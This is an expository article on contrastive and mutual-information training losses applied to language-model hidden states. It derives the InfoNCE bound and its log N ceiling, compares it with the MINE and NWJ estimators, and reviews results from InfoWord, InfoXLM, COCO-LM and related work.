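# Mutual-information and contrastive training objectives on the hidden states of language models

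## Mutual information, hidden states and the InfoNCE loss

During training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training loss grows as the probability of the true next word shrinks. To predict each word, the model computes a long series of vectors, called hidden states. Contrastive and mutual-information objectives are a second kind of loss, which acts directly on these vectors. They pull together pairs of vectors that should match, such as those of a sentence and its translation, and usually push apart pairs that should not.

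Researchers add these losses in the hope of improving downstream generalisation, meaning performance on tasks or data that the extra loss was not applied to. The theoretical case for them comes largely from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which introduced a loss called InfoNCE and linked it to mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Later papers often state this link in a single sentence, but it holds only under certain conditions, and there is a limit to how much mutual information the loss can establish.

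### Hidden states and the second loss

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, and these vectors are the first hidden states. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives the step as

h^(i+1) = h^i + F^i(h^i)

where F^i is the i-th block of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. A block has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. After the last layer the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total so that the results form probabilities.

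An extra loss could act on any of a model's hidden states. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, which together produce 3,200 vectors of 4,096 numbers each for a text of 100 tokens. In a model that generates text from left to right, only the last position has access to the whole input, so its hidden state is a natural choice for a single vector that represents a sentence. Encoders such as BERT process text in both directions, so any position can use the whole input. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) uses the hidden state of a special first token in such encoders.

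The effect of a loss also depends on the layer it is applied to. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a readout for every layer of eight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to see how early the model's eventual prediction can be decoded. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the readout already ranked the eventual prediction first at about 20% of positions after one layer. Across the eight models, roughly the first fifth of the layers gathered candidate words, the middle 59% sorted among them, and the last fifth converted the top candidate into a form that the output matrix can decode. A loss on the last layer therefore acts on vectors that earlier layers have already shaped for word prediction, while a loss on a middle layer acts on vectors in which the prediction is less settled.

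In the simplest arrangement the extra loss joins the main one as a weighted sum:

total loss = language-model loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The language-model loss is the average of −log p(true next token). The coefficient λ scales the auxiliary loss, so λ = 0 is ordinary training. The optimiser follows the gradient of the sum, so the weights that helped produce the chosen hidden state receive gradients from both losses. Weights above the chosen layer receive a gradient only from the language-model loss, because they don't affect that hidden state.

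Weighted mutual-information terms were used in training other models before they were applied to language models. In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) added one to the objective of a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic samples by trying to fool a second network. Because mutual information has no upper limit, they also clipped the term's gradient to keep it similar in size to the gradient of the main objective. Choosing λ for a language model also requires balancing the mutual-information term against the main loss.

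### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y,

I(X;Y) = E[ log ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) ]

where E is the average over pairs (x, y) that occur together. If X and Y are independent, the joint probability p(x,y) equals the product p(x) p(y), the logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. An equivalent form is H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X before seeing Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

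If a witness reports the result of a fair coin flip correctly nine times out of ten, the report reduces the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. The mutual information between the result and the report is this reduction, 0.531 bits or 0.368 nats.

Mutual information is also a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is D(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)], which is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same. For mutual information, P is the distribution of true pairs and Q is the distribution of pairs after shuffling the partners. An invertible re-encoding of either variable does not change mutual information, so rotating, stretching or shifting a vector has no effect on it.

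For the coin, the calculation is a sum of four terms. For hidden states, nobody knows p(x,y), and researchers have only samples. Belghazi and colleagues note that exact computation is feasible only for discrete variables or for a limited family of known distributions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why estimating the density from samples and plugging it into the formula fails. If each coordinate has range A and the finest detail of the density has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the number of coordinates of X and Y together. Two hidden states of 4,096 numbers each give K = 8,192. Even if the density is so smooth that A/a is only 2, an accurate estimate needs far more than 10^2466 samples. Many conventional methods break down at around ten dimensions.

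The argument assumes that the dependence between X and Y uses all those dimensions. Estimation is much easier when the dependence comes from a few underlying factors. Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained reliable estimates for such data, synthetic and 500-dimensional, from as few as 256 samples. Their data were fixed, however, whereas an auxiliary loss has to supply a useful gradient while the hidden states keep changing. *MIST* (2025), which presents an estimator learned from examples, still lists reliability during optimisation as an open challenge.

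### The InfoNCE loss

InfoNCE replaces the problem of estimating mutual information with a classification task. Van den Oord and colleagues designed it for contrastive predictive coding, in which an encoder turns a signal such as speech into a sequence of vectors and a second network summarises the sequence so far. The model is trained to use this summary to identify the true future vector among randomly chosen ones.

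Call the summary the anchor, x. Its true partner y₁ is the positive, and the two form a positive pair. The other candidates, y₂ to y_N, are the negatives. N counts all the candidates, including the positive. The loss is

L = −E[ log ( exp f(x,y₁) / Σⱼ exp f(x,yⱼ) ) ]

with the sum running over all N candidates. The fraction is a softmax, so L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of an N-way classifier whose correct answer is the positive.

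The function f is the critic, which scores how well two representations match. Van den Oord and colleagues used a product of the two vectors with a learned matrix between them. A common choice now, and the one in Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, is cosine similarity divided by a temperature τ:

f(x,y) = cos(x,y) / τ

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Notation varies between papers. Erol and colleagues use K for the number of negatives only, so their K is N − 1.

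Negatives require the least computation when they come from the training batch. In a batch of 256 pairs, each anchor has its own partner as the positive and the partners of the other 255 anchors as in-batch negatives. The model already computes those vectors for the positive pairs, so reusing them as negatives adds little computation.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate yᵢ is the true partner is its ratio p(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ) divided by the sum of the same ratios over all candidates. The best possible critic is therefore the logarithm of that ratio, plus any function of the anchor alone, because such a function cancels in the fraction. Mutual information is the average of this log ratio.

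Kong and colleagues point out that when the candidates are the entire vocabulary, InfoNCE is analogous to the standard cross-entropy loss for word prediction, with the context as one view and the missing word as the other. On this reading, an auxiliary InfoNCE loss introduces a new choice of pairs to a model already trained on a similar objective.

### From the loss to a lower bound

The claim to prove is

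I(X;Y) ≥ log N − L

Van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation to derive the InfoNCE lower bound on mutual information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first exact proof, a short one.

Let P be the distribution that the loss uses, in which x and y₁ are drawn jointly and y₂ to y_N are drawn independently from the marginal distribution of Y. Let Q differ only in that y₁ is also drawn independently from that marginal. The candidates y₂ to y_N are independent of x and y₁ and have the same distribution under P and Q, so they add nothing to the KL divergence, and D(P‖Q) = I(X;Y).

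Now use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. Take any positive function r of the anchor and the candidates, set t = rQ/P, and average over P. The left side becomes E_P[log r] − D(P‖Q) and the right side becomes E_Q[r] − 1. Rearranging gives

I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[log r] − E_Q[r] + 1

This holds for any r, good or bad. Choose N times the positive's share of the total score:

r = N × exp f(x,y₁) / Σⱼ exp f(x,yⱼ)

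Under Q all N candidates are independent draws from one distribution, and nothing sets y₁ apart from the rest. Each candidate has the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the expected share is 1/N and E_Q[r] = 1. The last two terms of the inequality cancel, which leaves

I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[log r] = log N − L

Nothing in the proof requires a good critic. A poor one gives a weak bound, possibly a negative one, but still a valid one.

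The proof requires the negatives to come from the same distribution as the positives. Suppose every positive is an English sentence and every negative a French one. A critic that ignores the anchor and scores English highly will bring the loss close to zero, so log N − L will be close to log N even if anchors and positives are independent. Sampling the training pairs independently avoids this. Several contrastive methods use hand-picked negatives, which may give a better training signal, but log N − L is then no longer guaranteed to be a bound on mutual information.

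### The log N ceiling

The positive's share of the total is at most 1, so L is at least zero and log N − L is at most log N. This ceiling is 1.386 nats (2 bits) with 4 candidates and 5.545 nats (8 bits) with 256. Doubling the number of candidates raises the ceiling by one bit, so showing that two vectors share 100 bits would take at least 2^100 candidates per anchor.

Abdelaleem and colleagues trained an InfoNCE estimator in batches of 128 on Gaussian data with known mutual information, which they raised in steps. The estimate followed the true value at first, then flattened out at about 7 bits, the ceiling of log₂ 128 set by the batch size.

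The InfoNCE bound falls short of the true value even below its ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculated the gap in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. When the true divergence is 2 bits, InfoNCE with four candidates can reach at most about 1.19 bits with any critic, although its ceiling is 2 bits. With 64 candidates, the maximum is about 1.93 bits. The gap shrinks as the number of candidates grows, but it remains for any finite number.

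The ceiling limits how much mutual information can be certified from the loss. It does not by itself limit what the model can learn, because the ideal critic is the same function whether N is 2 or 2,000. The useful information may also be small. Van den Oord and colleagues observe that an image may hold thousands of bits while its label, one of 1,024 categories, holds only 10. With 1,024 candidates, the ceiling is also 10 bits.

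### Two bounds without a ceiling

Other lower bounds escape log N. Let T be a critic, let P now stand for true pairs alone, and let Q stand for pairs with shuffled partners. The Donsker-Varadhan bound, which Belghazi and colleagues optimise with a neural network in their estimator MINE, is

I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp T]

The NWJ bound takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*:

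I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[exp(T − 1)]

This bound is the general inequality from the proof above with r = exp(T − 1). For any fixed critic, the Donsker-Varadhan bound is at least as high as this one, and both equal the true mutual information when the critic is ideal.

In exchange, both estimators have higher variance. Each contains an average of exponentials over shuffled pairs, which is dominated by a few rare pairs that look genuine. Small batches usually contain none of these pairs but occasionally include one. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that under some conditions the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. MINE is also biased in small batches, because the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Poole and colleagues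 show that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

InfoNCE, by contrast, has low variance, but its bias grows once the true mutual information exceeds log N. Poole and colleagues compared the estimators on 20-dimensional Gaussian data and found none with both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small. They also built a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE, in which a parameter α raises the upper limit on the estimate from log N to log(N/α) but increases the variance. A stable underestimate is appealing for training because each step has only one batch to compute the signal from.

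### A worked example

Take one anchor and four candidates. The anchor's cosine similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.1, 0 and −0.2 to the three negatives.

| Candidate | Similarity | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.457 | 0.9995 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.0003 |
| Negative | 0 | 0.186 | 0.0001 |
| Negative | −0.2 | 0.152 | 0.00002 |

At temperature 1, the exponentials are 2.460, 1.105, 1 and 0.819, which add up to about 5.38. The positive's share is 0.457, so the loss is −log 0.457, or about 0.783. Subtracting the loss from log 4, which is about 1.386, gives about 0.603 nats. At temperature 0.1, the similarities become 9, 1, 0 and −2 before exponentiation. The positive's share is then nearly 1, and the loss drops to about 0.0005. Log 4 minus the loss is about 1.386 nats, which is almost the maximum possible value.

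Changing only the critic, with the same vectors and data, more than doubled log N − L. This quantity therefore depends on the critic as well as on the data, and it may rise during training because the critic fits better, even if the hidden states contain no new information. The critic also limits how high it can go. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so at temperature 1 with four candidates, log N − L is at most about 1.05 nats.

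Neither figure measures how much information these vectors share, because the bound holds for the expected loss over many draws of anchors and candidates. The estimate from a single draw can, by chance, be well above the true mutual information or below zero. For example, if the true partner had been the candidate at −0.2, the loss at temperature 0.1 would have been about 11.0, and log 4 minus the loss would have been about −9.6.

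Temperature also affects how strongly the gradient pushes each negative away, because the push is proportional to that negative's softmax share. Suppose the negative with similarity 0.1 had similarity 0.8 instead. At temperature 1, the push on it would be about 2.2 times the push on the negative at 0. At temperature 0.1, it would be nearly 3,000 times as strong, and the loss would rise from 0.0005 to 0.313. At a low temperature, almost all of the push on negatives therefore falls on hard negatives, the ones most similar to the anchor.

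The softmax may not treat hard negatives correctly. Erol and colleagues argue that it implicitly assumes random noise with no upper limit, whereas cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. They adjusted the formula for scores near that limit and report consistent gains on five image benchmarks.

### What the choice of pairs assumes

The InfoNCE formula does not specify which items form a positive pair, and this is the most important decision. Pairing two items assumes that the differences between them do not matter. If a sentence is paired with its translation, the loss rewards hidden states that do not depend on the text's language, which helps cross-lingual search but harms language identification. If a sentence is paired with a paraphrase, the loss rewards hidden states that do not depend on tone or word order.

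The original speech experiments show how much the choice of positives can matter. Van den Oord and colleagues trained on 100 hours of read English, with the speech so far as the anchor and vectors from the next few 10-millisecond steps as positives. They tested whether a linear classifier could identify the speech sounds from the learned representation. Its accuracy was 28.5% when positives came from only the next two steps, barely above the 27.6% for an untrained network, but 64.6% when they came from up to twelve steps ahead. The reason may be that neighbouring slices of sound share so much trivial detail that matching them teaches the network little about speech, while slices 120 milliseconds apart share mainly the speaker's words and identity.

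Using negatives relies on the opposite assumption, that the other items differ from the anchor's partner in ways that matter. The same experiments also compared sources of negatives. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came only from other recordings by a mix of speakers, 64.6% when those recordings were all by the anchor's speaker, and 65.2% when all negatives came from the current recording. Accuracy was probably lower with mixed speakers because the critic could often identify the partner from the voice alone, without using the words.

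The assumption is sometimes wrong. A batch of customer messages may contain both "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my password, what now?" If one is the anchor, the loss treats the other's partner as a negative and pushes it away, even though it has the same meaning as the positive. Such an item is called a false negative. If its vector is identical to the positive's, the positive's share of the total is at most half, so the loss for that anchor cannot fall below log 2 ≈ 0.693 until the model gives the two items different vectors.

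Larger batches raise the log N ceiling, but they also produce more false negatives, which the loss wrongly trains the model to separate from the anchor. If one item in a thousand shares the anchor's meaning, a batch of 256 contains at least one false negative for about 23% of anchors, and a batch of 4,096 for about 98%.

Filtering out false negatives violates an assumption in the proof of the bound, that negatives are drawn at random from the whole distribution, including occasional duplicates. False negatives are mistakes only with respect to the task the hidden states are meant for. The proof does not establish whether a higher bound gives better representations.

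### Collapse and anisotropy

A loss that only pulls positive pairs together can be minimized by giving every input the same vector, which makes the vectors useless. This failure, in which different inputs receive nearly the same representation, is called collapse. InfoNCE discourages it by including negatives. If all vectors are identical, all N candidates get the same score, so the positive's softmax probability is 1/N, the loss is log N, and the lower bound on mutual information is zero. Any critic that can distinguish positives from negatives achieves a lower loss and a higher bound.

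*Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) expresses the same balance in terms of entropy. The mutual information between an input and its representation equals the entropy of representations over all inputs minus the average entropy for a single input. Positives shrink the second term by drawing the representations of different versions of one input together, and negatives keep the first term large. Methods that drop the negatives must prevent collapse another way.

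Anisotropy is a milder condition, in which representations crowd into a narrow range of directions, so that unrelated items look similar. The vectors may still be distinct and hold all their information. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.995. The shift is invertible, so mutual information is unchanged, but a cosine critic at temperature 1 now gives the two vectors nearly equal scores. An auxiliary loss that spreads such vectors out again can make them far easier to compare by cosine similarity without adding any information.

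## Pretraining with phrases and translations as positives: InfoWord and InfoXLM

InfoWord (2019) and InfoXLM (2020) add an InfoNCE loss to the pretraining of encoders like BERT. InfoWord pairs a sentence with a phrase removed from it, and InfoXLM pairs a sentence with its translation. Both build on the claim that ordinary word prediction already maximises a bound on mutual information, so another loss of the same kind was a natural extension.

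### Word prediction as a mutual-information objective

Kong and colleagues described three established methods in terms of two views of a text, an encoder for each view and a set of negatives. All three use the dot product of the two encoded views as the critic.

| Method | First view and its encoder | Second view and its encoder | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A word; lookup table | A nearby word; lookup table | The rest of the vocabulary, or a sample of it |
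| BERT | A text with words masked; transformer | A masked word; lookup table | The rest of the vocabulary |
| XLNet | The words visible under a random order; modified transformer | The next word in that order; lookup table | The rest of the vocabulary |

Skip-gram, from 2013, learns one fixed vector for each word by predicting the words near it. BERT's masked-word task selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and predicts the originals. XLNet predicts words in a random order. If the order for a five-word sentence is 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the model predicts the fourth word last, from the other four. Kong and colleagues treat XLNet's task as masked-word prediction with random limits on which positions can attend to which. In both BERT and XLNet, the loss is computed from the last layer's hidden state at the position of the word being predicted.

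The match with InfoNCE requires every word in the vocabulary to be equally frequent. Kong and colleagues state this condition, but no natural language meets it. Suppose a language has two words, one of which makes up 90% of all text, and neither depends on its context. A model that always predicts these frequencies has a loss L of 0.325 nats. The InfoNCE formula, log N − L with N = 2, estimates the mutual information between a word and its context as 0.368 nats, although the true value is zero.

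A simpler argument rescues the claim. Mutual information equals H(word) − H(word|context), and the cross-entropy loss L is never below H(word|context), so

I(context; word) ≥ H(word) − L

H(word) is a fixed property of the text, so lowering the loss raises the bound. The same is true of any classifier trained with cross-entropy. A spam filter, for example, maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between emails and their labels. The argument therefore can't be used to predict which views or encoders will produce useful hidden states. Skip-gram and BERT have nearly the same objective in this framework, and Kong and colleagues attribute most of the field's progress to better encoders.

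### InfoWord: a sentence and its missing phrase

Kong and colleagues then used the framework to design a new loss based on Deep InfoMax, which matches a representation of a whole image with representations of its regions. In InfoWord, the anchor is a sentence with an n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) masked out, and the positive is that n-gram. For example, the model might have to match "The committee ... after lunch" with "approved the annual budget". Without the mask, the task would be trivial because the sentence's representation would include the phrase.

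A single transformer encodes both views, and the hidden state of the special first token represents the sentence. The negatives are n-grams from other sequences in the batch. A batch contains about 10,000 n-grams, which puts the log N ceiling at about 9.2 nats. Most of the phrases are about five words long, and the masks cover 15% of each sequence. The combined loss is

total loss = λ_MLM × masked-word loss + λ_DIM × phrase loss

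Kong and colleagues set λ_MLM to 1.0 and chose λ_DIM from 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

The baseline, BERT-NCE, has the same masked-word loss as InfoWord but no phrase loss. The table compares the two on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, and on SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension test. The base models have 110 million parameters and the large ones have 340 million.

| Test | Baseline, base | InfoWord, base | Baseline, large | InfoWord, large |
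|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 50.8 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.0 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 65.9 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| QNLI (question answering as inference) | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| MNLI matched (inference) | 83.2 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| MNLI mismatched (inference) | 83.0 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
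| SQuAD 1.1, test F1 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

Scores improved clearly on CoLA and slightly on SQuAD at both model sizes. The other gains were less consistent, with sentiment scores falling for the base model and RTE scores for the large one. Scores also fell at both sizes on the mismatched half of MNLI, the most direct out-of-distribution test here because its texts come from genres absent from the training set.

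Other changes in training account for more of the improvement over the original BERT. On the SQuAD development set, the original base model has an F1 score of 88.5, the baseline 90.2 and InfoWord 90.7. Kong and colleagues attribute the baseline's advantage mainly to masking whole spans and training on one continuous text instead of two joined segments. On GLUE, InfoWord scores about the same as the original BERT at base size (78.9 against 78.8) and lower at large size (81.1 against 81.5).

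The phrase loss probably gave a small benefit on some tasks. Kong and colleagues found that its advantage on SQuAD was largest when they fine-tuned on the fewest examples. However, they don't report how much results varied between runs, and tuning λ_DIM gave InfoWord extra chances to do well. In a later experiment with a similar mixture, the contrastive loss also mattered less than the masked-word loss. *Bi-Granularity Contrastive Learning for Post-Training in Few-Shot Scene* (2021) reports tests on four GLUE tasks with 100 or 1,000 training examples. Removing the masked-word loss reduced results by up to 7.5%, and removing the contrastive loss reduced them by up to 1.4%.

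### Next-sentence prediction as a regulariser

The original BERT already had a contrastive auxiliary loss, next-sentence prediction, in which the model receives two sentences and classifies the second as the true continuation or a random sentence from the corpus. Cao and Xu (2020), in *Better Long-Range Dependency By Bootstrapping A Mutual Information Regularizer*, showed that this task trains a critic for a lower bound on the mutual information between neighbouring sentences. They used it to help LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learn connections across long stretches of text.

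Cao and Xu's method, first released in 2019, has two phases. The first adds next-sentence prediction on the LSTM's hidden states to the ordinary language-model loss. The second also rewards the model for making neighbouring sentences informative about each other under its own distribution. Sampling sentences from the model would be slow and give very noisy gradients, so they instead take nearby sentences from the corpus and weight them by the critic's scores.

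Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, fell on Penn Treebank, a small corpus of news text, from 55.97 to 55.02 with the first phase alone and to 54.65 with both. On WikiText-2, it fell from 63.33 to 61.67 and then to 61.37. The first phase, next-sentence prediction, therefore gave most of the gain. The second phase targets mutual information more directly, but it raised the estimated mutual information in text generated by the Penn Treebank models only from 0.47 to 0.48, with an error of 0.03. The estimate was 0.25 for text from the model trained with neither phase and 1.18 for real text.

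Next-sentence prediction did not last in transformer encoders. In the experiments for *RoBERTa* (2019), a more carefully tuned version of BERT, downstream results were as good or slightly better without it. Cao and Xu suggest that a strong encoder's hidden states already capture most of the information that neighbouring sentences share, so the extra loss can add little.

The choice of negatives is another possible explanation. A random sentence is usually about a different topic, so the model can reject it without following the argument of the text. *ALBERT* (2019) compares next-sentence prediction with a task whose negatives are the same two segments in the wrong order. The average downstream score was 79.0 with no sentence loss, 79.2 with next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with the ordering task. A model trained on next-sentence prediction judged order with only 52.0% accuracy, close to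 chance. The ordering task is more useful but further from the theory, because swapped segments are not independent draws and the loss no longer bounds the mutual information between sentences.

### InfoXLM: a sentence and its translation

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *InfoXLM*, applied the mutual-information argument across languages. They started from XLM-R, an encoder trained on masked-word prediction in about 100 languages, and continued its training with three losses of equal weight:

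total loss = masked-word loss + translation-masking loss + contrastive loss

The translation-masking loss, which predates InfoXLM, joins a sentence to its translation and masks words in both, so the model can use either language to fill a gap. If c₁ is the sentence, c₂ its translation and x₁ a word missing from c₁, the objective corresponds to

I(c₁, c₂; x₁) = I(c₁; x₁) + I(c₂; x₁ | c₁)

The first term is the information that the sentence's own context gives about the word. The second is what the translation adds.

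The contrastive loss compares whole sentences. A sentence and its translation form the positive pair, and the negatives come from a queue of 131,072 previously encoded sentences, which caps the mutual-information estimate at about 17 bits. A second copy of the encoder produces the vectors in the queue. At each step, its weights move 0.01% of the way towards those of the main encoder in the base model. This arrangement, called momentum contrast, keeps old and new vectors comparable. With 2,048 pairs per batch, the queue covers about 64 steps, in which the second encoder would move only about 0.6% of the way towards a fixed target. Chi and colleagues also joined each translation pair to another random pair, so that the model had to learn sentence boundaries and order.

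InfoXLM applies the contrastive loss to the first token's hidden state at layer 8 of 12 in the base model and layer 12 of 24 in the large one. The last layer has to predict words in a particular language, so its hidden states must differ between languages, while the contrastive loss makes the hidden states of translations similar. Earlier studies had found that middle layers represent different languages more similarly.

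The evidence for this choice is mixed. In a smaller version trained on 15 languages, layer 8 gave 76.45% accuracy on XNLI, a test of inference across languages, against 76.12% for the last layer. When Chi and colleagues removed the translation-masking loss, the last layer did better, with 75.85% against 75.58% for layer 8. The ordinary masked-word loss was still present in this second comparison, so a conflict with word prediction cannot fully explain why layer 8 did better in the first.

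### How much the contrastive term contributed

Chi and colleagues also trained a version without the contrastive term, on the same data and with both masking losses. For XNLI and MLQA, a question-answering test, they fine-tuned the models on English examples and tested them in several languages. Tatoeba is a retrieval test, in which the model finds a sentence's translation by cosine similarity, without fine-tuning. These are the base-size results:

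| Test | XLM-R | InfoXLM without contrast | InfoXLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy | 75.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| MLQA F1 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Tatoeba, into English | 57.6 | 65.3 | 77.8 |
| Tatoeba, from English | 59.5 | 64.6 | 80.6 |

Continued training with the masking losses gave two-thirds of the gain on XNLI and about three-quarters on MLQA. The contrastive term gave most of the gain in retrieval, the task closest to its training objective. The Tatoeba rows cover 14 language pairs that had translation data in training. Retrieval also improved on pairs without such data. InfoXLM beat XLM-R on 16 of these 22 pairs, with an average gain of 8.1 points, while the version without the contrastive term did worse than XLM-R.

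The contrastive and translation-masking losses partly duplicate each other. In the 15-language version of InfoXLM, adding the contrastive loss raised XNLI accuracy by 0.21 points with translation masking and by 0.52 points without it, from 75.33% to 75.85%. Removing momentum contrast from the model without translation masking reduced accuracy to 75.32%, so the InfoNCE loss alone was not enough to improve transfer.

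Seed noise makes the half-point XNLI gain from InfoXLM's contrastive term harder to judge. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, fine-tuned XLM-R with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.5 points on XNLI. If InfoXLM's runs varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The gain would be suggestive but not conclusive, even without counting variation between pretraining runs.

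Wu and Dredze also tested their own contrastive loss. The positives were last-layer hidden states of matching words in translated sentences, and the negatives were other words in the batch. On XLM-R, the loss gave no clear improvement on any of four tasks. XNLI accuracy was 76.4% without it and between 76.0% and 76.1% with it, while a larger XLM-R without it reached 80.4%. These results are evidence against a general benefit from aligning languages, but they do not directly replicate InfoXLM because Wu and Dredze used word pairs and much smaller batches.

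A more recent experiment may explain why retrieval improved so much more than transfer. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R with every combination of a sentence-level InfoNCE loss, a word-level contrastive loss and masked-word prediction, and evaluated each with three seeds. They then trained these models to classify English sentences by topic and tested them in nine languages. When they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier, the sentence loss alone raised accuracy from 72% to between 82% and 87%. Continued masked-word prediction alone changed it by −4 to +2 points, so the extra training cannot account for the improvement. When they fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy was already 88%, and the sentence loss changed it by at most one point.

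Contrastive training can thus make information easier to read from the hidden states, even if full fine-tuning could recover most of that information without it. This fits InfoXLM's results, since Tatoeba uses the hidden states as they are, while XNLI and MLQA let fine-tuning change them. Veitsman and colleagues also found that the gradients of the alignment and task losses were often nearly perpendicular, so reducing one loss did little to reduce the other.

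### What later pretraining kept

Members of the InfoXLM team soon dropped the contrastive loss. *XLM-E* (Chi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used a small model to replace some words in a text or translation pair, and trained the main model to detect the replacements. It scored 76.6% on XNLI and 68.3 on MLQA, against 76.5% and 68.1 for InfoXLM, with about a hundredth of the total computation. Its architecture also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, but it shows that a model can reach these transfer scores without a contrastive term.

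InfoXLM remained better at retrieval. On the 14 Tatoeba pairs, it found 80.6% of translations from English, against 74.4% for XLM-E. Without the replacement task on translation pairs, XLM-E found only 55.8%. Translation data can therefore produce much of the improvement in retrieval even without a contrastive objective. *On the Role of Parallel Data in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2022) reports that machine translations can bring benefits similar to those of human translations.

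More recent encoder pretraining has done without translation pairs. In *mmBERT* (2025), Marone, Weller and colleagues trained an encoder by masked-word prediction on 3 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages. It scored 77.1% on XNLI, against 74.6% for the base XLM-R in the same tests. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), Leino and Tiedemann varied the share of translated sentences in pretraining and found a minimal effect on how well languages aligned. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), joining documents to their translations did not consistently improve language understanding by itself, but a two-stage approach did. These two studies tested translations as training text, so they don't show what a contrastive loss would have added.

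*COCO-LM* (Meng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) kept a contrastive loss in English pretraining, chiefly to reduce anisotropy. Its authors had found that random pairs of sentences had cosine similarities of about 0.8 in RoBERTa and 0.9 in ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words. The positives were two altered copies of one text, one with some words replaced and the other cropped to 90% of its length. The other sequences in the batch were the negatives, and the loss acted on the first token's hidden state. COCO-LM beat earlier models by more than a point on GLUE, but it also had a new word-correction loss, so we can't credit the margin to the contrastive loss alone. Mutual information is also an unlikely explanation, because with cosine similarity and a temperature of 1, log N − L can never exceed 2 nats, however large the batch.

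Contrastive training remains standard for multilingual embedding models, which are used for retrieval and comparison. Models that generate text are usually trained without it, but some recent methods use it in continued training. *AlignX* (2025) adds a contrastive loss on translation pairs at an intermediate layer, as InfoXLM did, and *CCL-XCoT* (2025) adds one at the final hidden state.

Averaging hidden states may not be the best way to represent a sentence in these models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) took models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks and trained them to route translations similarly, without using negatives. Average scores rose in 13 of 14 combinations of model and language, and the mean change over all 14 was a gain of 0.9 points. In a smaller comparison on one model, aligning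 the routing raised the Sinhala score from 26.1 to 26.8 and the Hungarian score from 37.4 to 38.1. Aligning averaged hidden states by cosine similarity instead raised the Sinhala score to 26.3 and lowered the Hungarian score to 36.9.

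## Spreading sentence and token representations apart: SimCSE and SimCTG

COCO-LM added a contrastive loss chiefly to reduce anisotropy, but changed so much else that the effect of the loss is hard to isolate. The effect of such a loss is easier to see in SimCSE (2021), which spreads out the vectors of whole sentences, and SimCTG (2022), which spreads out the vectors of the tokens within one text. Both can make cosine similarity much more informative, but they help far less on tasks that don't use it. Most of the models in a later survey did not have the problem SimCTG was designed to fix.

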